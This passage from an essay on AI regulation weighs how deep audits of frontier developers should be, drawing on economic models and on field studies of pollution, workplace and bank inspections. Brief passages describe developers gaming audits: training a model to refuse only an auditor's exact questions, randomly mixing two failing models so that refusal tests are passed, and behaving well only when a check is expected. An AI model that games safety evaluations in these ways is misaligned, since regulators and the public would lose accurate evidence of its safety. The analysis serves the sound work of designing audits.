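Checking more often and demanding more data therefore solve different problems. An auditor who checked every report would still miss the company with tiny samples, and demanding large samples would not catch the company that behaves only when it expects a check. Burnat and Davidson think secret audit dates would make it riskier to behave only when expecting a check, though they did not simulate this. A developer in Illinois will know roughly when to expect its yearly audit. The simulated companies follow fixed scripts, so the results show which tricks can work but not which ones real companies would choose.

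*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that adapts to enforcement. When the regulator detects and punishes harmful conduct, the firm can either stop or pay for a redesign that causes harm in a new way, which the regulator must then detect. The paper is about regulators that use AI to monitor firms, but an AI developer might respond similarly to a bad audit, for example by training its model to refuse the auditor's exact questions and little else.

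For example, suppose the harmful conduct earns a firm $5 million a month, each punishment costs it $4 million, and each redesign costs it $8 million. If the regulator takes four months to detect a new version, a redesign earns the firm $20 million and costs it $12 million, including the next punishment, so the firm keeps redesigning. If detection takes three months, the regulator handles four cases a year instead of three, but a redesign still earns $15 million and the harm continues all year. If detection takes two months, a redesign earns only $10 million, less than it costs, so the firm stops after its first punishment.

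Jin and colleagues find a threshold of this kind. Better monitoring below the threshold may add to the regulator's workload without reducing harm, and even above it, the firm does harm until the regulator first catches the firm. A modest increase in audit depth may therefore achieve little unless penalties also rise. In the example, a punishment of $8 million would make redesigns unprofitable even at three months. Jin and colleagues add that when officials must review every alert themselves, false alarms matter as much as the rate of detection.

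### What more queries cannot reveal

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when black-box access is enough for an auditor. Each developer knows how its model tends to perform, while the regulator sees only a sample of test results. The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on those results. It aims for developers that meet the standard to expect more than the fee back and for the rest to expect no profit, so that non-compliant developers choose not to enter.

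Singh and colleagues prove that this works only if every random mixture of failing models also fails the standard. Checklists with several requirements often break this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 85 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks and at least 85 per cent of those for help with biological weapons. Model A refuses every cyberattack request but only 80 per cent of the biological weapons requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that picks A or B with equal probability for each request passes, because it refuses 90 per cent of each kind.

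The regulator cannot solve this by redesigning the licence. If models A and B each earn no more than the fee on average, an equal mixture of them also earns no more than the fee. A sound developer with a single model that refuses 90 per cent of both kinds of request would get the same test results as the mixture, so it would not earn a profit either and would stay out of the market.

More queries would not help the auditor tell the two developers apart, because their results follow the same pattern however many the auditor collects. An auditor who could see how each developer assigns requests to models would notice the difference immediately. This is a stronger argument for access beyond the black box than the usual complaint that queries cover too few cases. The difference could matter for safety if attackers learned how to reach the weaker model.

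Singh and colleagues offer two ways to address the problem, each with a drawback. The regulator could use one combined score, but models A and B would then pass with an average refusal rate of 90 per cent. It could also set a standard that no mixture of failing models can meet, but this would exclude some sound developers.

In one of their experiments, the regulator tested two systems that tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. One system relied heavily on the background and could not earn back its fee of 15. The other earned the maximum of 250. Almost all the difference came from photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land. As in Blattner and colleagues' model, the most useful evidence comes from cases where a bad system would behave differently from a good one.

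### Testing in stages when developers are optimistic

Singh and colleagues assume that developers know how well their models perform. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), nobody knows how much harm a new AI product will do. Developers tend to be more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot observe how optimistic each developer is.

Liability is less effective when developers are optimistic. If a developer must pay for all the harm it causes and agrees with the regulator about the risks, it makes the best decisions for society. But suppose a product would bring in $30 million, and the regulator expects it to do $100 million of harm. A developer that expects only $10 million of harm will release it. Charging for the expected harm in advance does not fully solve the problem, because the right charge depends partly on the developer's beliefs. If the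 regulator asked about them, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the release directly. When the expected harm is high enough, the regulator first allows only a trial with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the product depending on the results. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a trial, though Anthropic chose to run it.

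The size of the trial is the closest thing to audit depth in their model. A bigger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but it exposes more people to it. Let *N* be the population and *κ* the number of users that would reveal the harm for certain, and suppose that a trial with *m* users reveals it with probability √(*m* ÷ *κ*). The best size is then

*m* = *κ* × (*Λ* × *N* ÷ 2*κ*)², up to a maximum of *κ*,

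where *Λ* is the benefit per person of being able to act on the results later, divided by the expected net harm to society from each person in the trial. If *N* is 100 million, *κ* is 1 million and *Λ* is 0.01, the trial should have 250,000 users and has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the harm. If *Λ* doubles, the trial should have the full million.

The trial produces information that neither side had before. It does not separate safe developers from risky ones, and the model leaves out precautions that developers could take or skip unobserved. In the model, everyone sees the results, whereas a real developer might run an easy trial, like the superficial tests in the previous section. The trial is useful only if the regulator can withdraw the product afterwards, which is impossible once a developer has published an AI model's weights. An early draft by Guerreiro and the same colleagues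 described testing with approval as helpful but not fully efficient, so the stronger result depends on the model's setup.

### Giving auditors a reason to look

Private auditors may investigate less deeply than the law allows. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market of private auditors in which auditors and developers gradually adopt whatever strategies earn the most. They argue against paying auditors only for catching unsafe behaviour, because developers will adjust to the quality of the auditor they face.

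Suppose a good audit costs an auditor $2 million more than a poor one, and developers take care only when they face a good auditor. If auditors earn a bounty for each danger they catch, good auditors lose $2 million because careful developers leave them nothing to find, while poor auditors also find nothing but avoid the extra cost. Bova and his co-authors propose paying auditors unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. With a fee of $5 million, a good auditor keeps $3 million after its extra costs. A poor one earns less on average if somebody discovers its failures more than 40 per cent of the time.

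The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke a lenient IVO's licence works similarly. Both schemes need a second inspector who can find what the auditor missed, so the regulator cannot leave all deep auditing to the private market.

### Letting developers choose

A regulator could also offer terms that lead developers to reveal their own riskiness. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed letting each company either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter duties, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability for all the harm it causes. He argues that regulators often cannot see a company's costs, motives or daily behaviour, so they should design rules under which the company's choice provides the information.

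Suppose that transparency costs a developer $20 million in staff time and lost secrets. The auditor finds a risky developer's hidden danger 90 per cent of the time, and the developer then pays a $200 million penalty. An accident would do $1 billion of harm. A safe developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing one, and a risky developer has a 15 per cent chance.

| Type of developer | Expected cost of transparency | Expected cost of strict liability |
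|---|---|---|
| Safe | $20 million | $50 million |
| Risky | $200 million | $150 million |

Safe developers choose the auditor and risky ones choose liability, so the regulator learns every developer's type without auditing them all. The risky developers have a reason to take care because they will pay for any accident.

A menu may therefore let a regulator do fewer deep audits, but shallow audits would still not be enough. In this example, the developers separate only if the auditor finds the danger at least 65 per cent of the time. If the auditor found it only half the time, transparency would cost a risky developer $120 million, and that developer would choose the lighter duties too.

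The regulator must also promise not to inspect developers that choose liability, and keep that promise. Choosing liability largely reveals that a developer is risky, so officials will then want to inspect it. If developers expect an inspection, the risky ones may no longer choose liability. This is Crémer's commitment problem again, but here keeping the promise might be worse than breaking it, because the regulator would know least about the most dangerous companies.

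### Developers that do not know their type

A developer bases this choice on how risky it believes it is. Suppose a risky developer in the example wrongly puts its chance of an accident at 5 per cent. It chooses transparency, and the auditor will probably discover the mistake. If it instead puts the chance at 1 per cent, it expects liability to cost only $10 million, so it avoids the auditor. The most overconfident developers could therefore receive the least scrutiny. Guerreiro and colleagues' argument about optimism implies that they will also take too little care.

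The menu gives an uncertain developer a reason to find out more about its own risk. If it thinks it is equally likely to be safe or risky, its expected cost is $110 million under transparency and $100 million under liability. If it knew its type, it could choose the cheaper option and pay $85 million on average. It would therefore spend up to $15 million investigating itself before choosing. This incentive is an advantage over a simple duty to disclose.

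### Harm that a developer cannot pay for

Liability can replace information because a developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to take care even if nobody watches it. This stops working when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose the $500 billion company in the earlier example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $5 trillion catastrophe if it is safe and a 3 in 100,000 chance if it is risky. The expected harm is $50 million or $150 million, as before, but the company can pay only a tenth of the damage, so its expected liability is $5 million if it is safe and $15 million if it is risky. Both amounts are less than the $20 million cost of transparency, so every developer avoids the auditor and none has enough reason to take care.

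Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a version of their model that caps what a developer pays at its revenue. In that version, liability for actual harm fails even when the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but staged testing with approval still works. They also note that officials may struggle to measure harm or trace it to a particular model, which weakens liability further.

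A regulator could make a choice between an audit and strict liability work by offering strict liability only to companies that can pay for the worst harm they might cause. Strict liability might suit a company that uses AI to sort job applications. Probably no frontier developer would qualify, so they would all have to accept the audit. Compulsory insurance would have the same limitation.

### What a fuller model would need

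None of these models lets the regulator choose the overall depth of an audit when the developer has both a hidden type and hidden care. Blattner and colleagues fix the amount that the auditor can see. In Singh and colleagues' model, developers have hidden types but cannot improve. Burnat and Davidson allow developers to improve, but their auditor has a fixed total amount of accuracy to divide up.

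The earlier licence example suggests a starting point. There, the hope of renewal made care worth 20 to a developer, but only if the audit did not reveal its type. Care cost 15. Suppose the regulator can set two parts of the audit's depth separately. Let *t* be the chance that the audit reveals the developer's type, and *c* the chance that it reveals a lack of care, for which the law imposes a binding fine *F*. The developer takes care if

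20 × (1 − *t*) + *c* × *F* ≥ 15.

With a fine of 20, a regulator that never learns a developer's type can rely on the threat of closure. One that learns the type half the time must detect a lack of care at least 25 per cent of the time, and one that always learns the type must detect it at least 75 per cent of the time. A regulator can therefore investigate a developer's type without removing the incentive to take care, as long as it also investigates the developer's care thoroughly enough.

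If incidents are a hundred times rarer, as with catastrophes, the 20 in the formula becomes 0.2, and the regulator has to detect a lack of care about 75 per cent of the time whether or not it learns the type. Learning the type then does almost no harm, but the regulator can make developers careful only by obtaining evidence about their care.

A complete model would also let the developer decide how much to investigate its own systems. It would limit *F* to what the developer can pay, so *c* would have to rise when the necessary fine exceeds that limit. It would also include rival developers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, describe a model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, and competition between them makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information. A regulator that oversees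 several rivals may therefore need deeper audits than one that oversees a single company.

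## Experiments on monitoring and inspection

Economic models can show how a deeper audit might help or backfire, but they can't show which effect is larger in practice, as experiments can. If researchers choose at random which factories get closer inspection, the chosen factories should otherwise resemble the rest, so any later difference probably comes from the inspection. The experiments described here mostly studied small factories, ordinary employees or students, and none involved AI developers. They tested three changes: more truthful information, more frequent checks, and tighter control of people at work.

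### Making auditors report honestly

The Indian state of Gujarat has an audit scheme with the same main weakness as the Illinois one. Since 1996, its High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and ruled that auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

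The safeguards did not work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 (roughly $500), so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Officials assumed the reports were unreliable and barely used them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 small and medium-sized plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit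 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The repeat readings showed that auditors working under the old rules often understated pollution. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, these auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, where a report would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

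The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not simply attract more honest ones.

Pollution fell too, though this result is less certain. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Water pollution fell by more, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants strongly influenced the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction dropped to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of plants.

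The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. Suppose such a penalty costs a plant $50,000 and cleaning up costs $10,000. A truthful report would cost a slightly dirty plant at most $5,000 on average, so it would keep polluting, while a very dirty plant would lose at least $35,000 on average and so would clean up. More truthful audits changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely to follow. If the Illinois Attorney General rarely sought fines, an honest auditor there might change very little.

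Auditors were supposed to make the same visits and measure the same pollutants under both sets of rules, so the experiment tested the quality of information while the formal depth of the audit stayed the same. It could not show which part of the reform mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the reformed scheme became eligible at once, so there was no randomized comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even if repeat readings were taken. A government that assigned auditors to AI developers but never checked their work could not count on repeating the Gujarat result.

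About 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment filed no audit report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close plants that did not file. The estimated fall in pollution was smaller among plants that did file, which suggests that some of the dirtiest plants under the old rules had avoided the audit. A mandatory AI audit would similarly need a penalty for refusing access at least as large as the penalty for failing.

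Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but the benefit estimate relies on uncertain figures for the harm pollution does. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers who repeat the readings start colluding with the auditors.

### Inspecting more often

Gujarat's regulator also has its own inspectors. In a second experiment, run at the same time, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of official inspections at randomly chosen plants. The team's 2014 working paper reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution rules, but no more likely to receive a costly penalty. Their average pollution did not fall significantly, and compliance with the limits rose only slightly.

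The extra inspections mostly went to the wrong plants. Officials already had some idea of which plants were dirty and concentrated their own visits there. Half of plants received less than one inspection a year, while those expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the officials' own visits did, and officials punished only extreme polluters severely. Pande and Ryan (2023), two members of the team, describe Indian environmental regulation as a system of large, infrequent penalties that does little to make factories reduce pollution. In such a system, finding one more minor violation gives a factory little reason to change.

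Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how officials choose which plants to inspect. In the model's simulations, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Information about which plants were risky let officials send inspectors where they would reduce pollution most. This is good evidence for screening, although it comes from a model and not from a direct randomized comparison. Duflo and colleagues also judged the officials' information to be poor and estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

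The Gujarat simulations favour letting officials use their judgement to decide where to inspect. This is compatible with the theory of commitment, which seemed to favour binding officials to rules, because Crémer's problem arises when officials use their judgement to decide whether to punish.

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so choosing which companies to inspect matters less. An auditor could still choose what to examine inside each one. A fixed yearly audit that gives every model and department equal time would resemble Gujarat's random visits. An auditor who knows that one team has repeatedly postponed its tests can start with that team.

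### Do inspections make workplaces safer?

Two US studies measured harm itself, in the form of workplace injuries. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected companies in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar uninspected ones. Levine (2012) told Congress in testimony of the same title that inspected companies had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards, and that their injury costs fell by 26 per cent. The improvement appeared to last for at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a company's chance of survival.

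The study's design was weaker than that of a clinical trial, to which Levine compared it. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to pick the comparison companies themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip companies on their list, and some of those companies may have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, the Department of Labor, in its review of the study, classed the design as non-experimental and rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

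The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection, covering 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, being selected reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over four years. Only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces were inspected, so the effect of an inspection was about 4 per cent, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

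This effect is much smaller than the one in California, but the study was better designed. The estimate may be too low, because 24 per cent of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which made the two groups more alike. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated in the version published in 2023, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Even at the lower estimate, with each inspection costing about $3,400, the agency spent about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

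Both studies measured the effect of a complete inspection, including any orders to repair faults and fines, so they cannot show whether companies became safer because they feared punishment or because the inspector pointed out a hazard nobody had noticed. If inspections work mainly by pointing out hazards, even an AI audit with no penalty attached could reduce harm, provided the developer wants to fix what the auditor finds.

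Levine also explained why the California study used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that companies keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find that these logs are incomplete and order companies to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace is safer. In the late 1980s, recorded injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. AI developers also keep their own incident records, so a regulator who saw more reported incidents after the first mandatory audits would not know whether safety had worsened or record-keeping had improved.

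### The expectation of a check

Levine acknowledged that the California study could not measure the effect of expecting an inspection, because every company in the dangerous industries faced the same threat.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured corruption in publicly funded road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Officials normally faced about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen villages, Olken had the government announce before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate what they should have cost. In the villages that expected an audit, the share of spending that the engineers could not account for was about 8 percentage points lower. But officials there also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to object to. This resembles the prediction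 in Burnat and Davidson's model that scrutiny of one kind of harm can shift behaviour towards another.

In the United States, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied call-centre workers who asked the public for charitable donations. Their pay rose with the number of pledges they recorded, so they could profit by inventing some. The company checked by calling back people recorded as having pledged. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported to the call centres, while still checking enough calls to know how much cheating there was. Neither the workers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

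Many workers cheated more when the company seemed to be catching fewer false pledges, as the inequality in the first section predicts. But a substantial share did not change their behaviour, and workers who felt that the company treated them well were less likely to take advantage of the apparent drop in monitoring. The experiment isolates the effect of the perceived chance of getting caught, because the pay scheme and the true amount of cheating that the company could observe stayed the same. It suggests that some people will take care without an audit, though a regulator cannot easily tell in advance who they are.

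### When control reduces effort

People may also resent control and do less because of it. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave one student in each pair 120 points and let that student transfer any number to a partner, who received twice as many. The partner could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. When partners imposed a minimum of 5 points, the average transfer was about 12, compared with 25 when they left the choice free. With a minimum of 10, it was about 17.5 instead of 23. With a minimum of 20, the difference almost disappeared, because the rule prevented small transfers.

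Later results weakened this finding. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 students, using the two lower minimums. Some students gave less when their partner imposed a minimum, but the effect was mostly too small to make control a bad choice for the partner. The original experiment also varied only the rule and gave partners no extra information about the students they controlled, so a regulator may learn more from it about minimum standards than about how much information an audit should obtain.

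*Does monitoring decrease work effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2008) reports an experiment closer to auditing. Participants playing workers did a real task, and participants playing employers could check on them. More checking generally led to more work, but there was some evidence that checking above a certain level reduced effort, depending partly on whether the two people had a personal connection. A frontier developer's relationship with its regulator is much less personal. The effect might be more relevant to a small outside team that works beside the developer's safety staff for months, since those staff could take repeated checks as a sign of distrust.

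Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, found a different drawback of observation at a huge mobile phone factory in China. Students he had placed on the production lines as workers noticed that their coworkers had found faster ways to assemble phones but hid them whenever managers were watching. Explaining a new method to a manager took time and risked a reprimand for breaking the rules. Bernstein then had curtains put up around a few randomly chosen lines so that managers could not see them from the factory floor. Output on these lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent.

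Managers could still count the finished phones, so the experiment separates watching how people work from measuring what they produce. It supports Prat's warning that people who know their decisions are visible may do whatever looks correct. Staff at an AI company might follow the approved test plan in front of an auditor even if they suspected that a different test would reveal more. But safety is much harder to measure than phone output, and a shortcut that workers hide may be a clever improvement on a production line but a skipped safety review at an AI developer, which an auditor should find. The experiment also covered few production lines and does not settle whether privacy helps elsewhere.

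The wider evidence gives little reason to expect observation alone to have a large effect in either direction. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers and found almost no relationship between monitoring and performance, but slightly more stress among monitored workers. Many of the underlying studies were not experiments, and companies use monitoring for very different purposes, so the average may hide cases where it works well.

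### From small plants to frontier developers

The experiments changed different things, so their results do not all bear on the same decision about an AI audit.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues (2013) | Who chose, paid and checked the auditors | Required visits and measurements; the regulator's powers to punish |
| Duflo and colleagues (2018) | Number of official inspections | Pollution limits; powers to punish |
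| Levine and colleagues; the federal lottery | Whether a workplace had an inspection | Safety rules and fines |
| Olken | Announced chance of an audit | The road-building programme |
| Nagin and colleagues | How much cheating the company appeared to catch | The pay scheme; how much cheating the company could really detect |
| Falk and Kosfeld | Whether the partner set a minimum | What the partner knew |
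| Bernstein | Whether managers could see the work | Measurement of output |

The Gujarat audit reform is the most relevant to AI because it involved companies, outside auditors and a regulator that could impose penalties. But its factories each had less than about $2 million in reported capital investment, and the companies in the California study had 34 employees on average. The owner of a small factory who fears losing the electricity supply can order a repair the same day. In a company with thousands of employees, the engineer who skips a test may never feel the effect of a fine, so managers have to respond to the penalty by changing instructions, budgets and promotions. A large company can also afford lawyers to dispute an auditor's findings. But a large developer has more to lose from bad publicity and already employs staff to respond to regulators. These differences could make the response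 to an audit weaker or stronger, and none of the experiments can show which.

Repeat checks should carry over best, at least for the technical part of an audit. A second team could run the same tests on a stored copy of the same model and compare the results, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. A judgement about whether a safety plan was adequate would be harder to repeat, since two honest auditors might disagree. Random assignment would also need changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex, because a new auditor needs time to learn how the company operates. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year, far more than could now carry out a deep audit of a frontier developer.

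All the field experiments also studied harms or misconduct common enough to count within a few years. The federal safety inspectors visited workplaces that had about five serious injuries a year, so researchers could detect a small improvement across thousands of sites. An AI regulator could run a similar study of minor incidents, such as failures of a safety filter, but not of catastrophes. For catastrophes, it would have to measure a developer's care directly, for example by checking how many required tests the developer had completed.

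None of the experiments varied how much a regulator learned about a firm's type. Even the more accurate readings in Gujarat could not distinguish a firm's type from its care, so the experiments did not test Crémer's argument. A direct test would randomly give some enforcement officials a file on each firm's underlying riskiness, while others saw only its latest violations. Firms would have to know beforehand which kind of official they would face. Researchers could then see whether the better-informed officials were more lenient towards sound firms, and whether those firms took less care because they expected leniency. A regulator of hundreds of small factories could run this experiment, but there are too few frontier AI developers to run it on them.

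## Statistical studies of regulated firms

Regulators usually focus inspections on the firms that worry them rather than choosing firms at random, so closely watched firms tend to have worse records even if scrutiny helps. Economists therefore look for changes in scrutiny that are unrelated to a firm's riskiness, such as those caused by an office move or a fixed calendar. These natural experiments are less reliable than randomized ones because something else may have changed at the same time, but some cover large companies and costly failures that no researcher could arrange.

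### Lenders that supervisors stopped visiting

Until 1983, an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised the savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly made home mortgages) in five states. That September it moved to Dallas, which had better flight connections. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, and only two of those who stayed on worked in the field. Between them they had almost 500 lenders to watch. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

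Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered lenders in these states with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. In their 2018 draft, they report that examinations fell by 28 per cent after the move, and that many of the rest took part of a day instead of several days. The lenders responded by making riskier property loans. By the end of 1985, these loans made up over 7 percentage points more of their assets than the comparison predicted. The average lender's capital was only about 3.5 per cent of its assets, so losing half the value of the extra loans would have wiped out that capital. The lenders also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster than others. In the draft, they roughly estimate that the gap in supervision caused 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

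The lenders' reported capital ratios rose slightly relative to other lenders', but only because they counted more items such as goodwill as capital, which cannot absorb losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets. Officials who relied on the reported ratios would have thought the lenders were becoming safer. A regulator that sees only an AI developer's published safety reports could make the same mistake.

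The main alternative explanation is the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which hurt Texas and Louisiana. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state depended much on oil, and found that Arkansas lenders still took more risk. Similar commercial banks in the affected states had a different supervisor and showed no such change. The increase in risky lending also stopped in early 1986, when about 250 staff from other districts arrived for a six-week inspection campaign, and an oil shock would not explain that timing.

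Screening worsened along with care. Lenders that failed in the affected states were about three times as likely as other failed lenders to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier. Supervisors were slower to close them, which made the failures more expensive.

This is strong evidence that some scrutiny is better than almost none, but it does not show how deep the scrutiny should be. It also cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of enforcement, because the lenders lost both the people who would have found their bad loans and the people who would have told them to stop making them.

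### What extra supervision adds

The choice in auditing frontier developers will mostly be between some scrutiny and more scrutiny. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, made this comparison among large American banking companies. The Federal Reserve supervises them through twelve regional districts, and each district pays most attention to its largest banks. A bank that ranks third in a district of small banks might rank tenth in a district of larger ones and get less attention there. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that a district's five largest banks receive 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

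Hirtle and her co-authors matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. In the 2019 version of their paper, non-performing loans as a share of lending were 15 to 25 per cent lower at the top-ranked banks. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with 9 to 10 per cent lower earnings volatility. The difference in risk was larger during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly.

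A bank that dominates its region may be safer for other reasons, though, such as facing less competition and so having more secure profits to protect. The researchers matched banks on market share and many other characteristics, and their results held up in several alternative comparisons, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations. They also measured how many hours supervisors spent but not how well supervisors used that time.

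If knowing these banks better made supervisors more forgiving, as Crémer's model predicts, something else outweighed the effect. Supervisors may have used some of the extra hours to demand changes, so they did not have to rely on a threat of later punishment. Hirtle and her co-authors also suggest that attention from supervisors may give a bank's risk managers more influence over colleagues pursuing short-term profit. An audit could do the same for a safety team that is often overruled on launch dates, even if the law set no fine.

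Rezende and Wu used a cutoff in the rules on how often banks must be examined. Banks examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits. This is closer to a test of audit frequency, but in each examination the examiners both learn about the bank and tell it what to fix.

### Two supervisors, one bank

Supervisors may also see a problem and choose not to act on it. American law provides an unusual way to study this, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks under the same rules. The law fixes the rotation, so neither can time its examinations for when a bank is doing well. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered the years 1996 to 2010 and banks with assets below $10 billion, which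 were examined every 12 or 18 months.

Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported worse loans and held more capital, and they seem to have admitted problems when a stricter examiner was due. Agarwal and colleagues warn that inconsistent oversight delays corrective action. Banks whose state supervisors were more lenient towards them were more likely to get into severe difficulty later.

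The comparison of ratings is convincing because the bank and the rules stay the same. But a state supervisor who lowers fewer ratings may have excused problems or missed them. Agarwal and colleagues find support for both explanations, but none for the theory that supervisors were lenient in the hope of jobs at the banks. Some state supervisors cared more about the local economy, which would make them reluctant to punish a local lender, and some had fewer staff and less money. The link between leniency and later difficulties is weaker evidence, since a state with lenient supervisors may also have had a weaker economy.

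The results support one part of Crémer's argument, that officials with a reason to spare a firm will often do so, but they do not show that learning more made officials more lenient. If anything, the differences in staff and money suggest that some of the leniency came from officials knowing too little.

The rotation also exposed the leniency, because a second supervisor kept grading the same banks. The engineers' repeat readings in Gujarat exposed false reports in much the same way.

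### Cleaner air on monitored days

A firm can also adjust its behaviour to the timing of a check. Many official air monitors in the United States take a reading only every sixth day, which costs about half as much as daily readings. For years, the US Environmental Protection Agency published the monitoring schedule in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure air pollution around these monitors on every day of the six-day cycle.

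Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had approached the legal limit, and close to zero when its air had been clean. In the working paper, Zou also found that the gap disappeared after a monitor closed, and did not appear around monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. These patterns suggest that the gap was a response to the monitoring schedule, since it is hard to think of anything else that would change every six days in just those places.

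It is still uncertain who reduced the pollution. Whole counties pass or fail the standard, so a single factory would have little reason to cut its emissions for the county's benefit. Zou found that local governments were 10 per cent more likely to begin a public air quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less, but there were only about 100 extra warnings in ten years, so they probably explain little of the gap.

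The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated Zou's analysis with later data and a different measure of pollution. Both found that readings can miss pollution, but their results differ on which monitors miss it.

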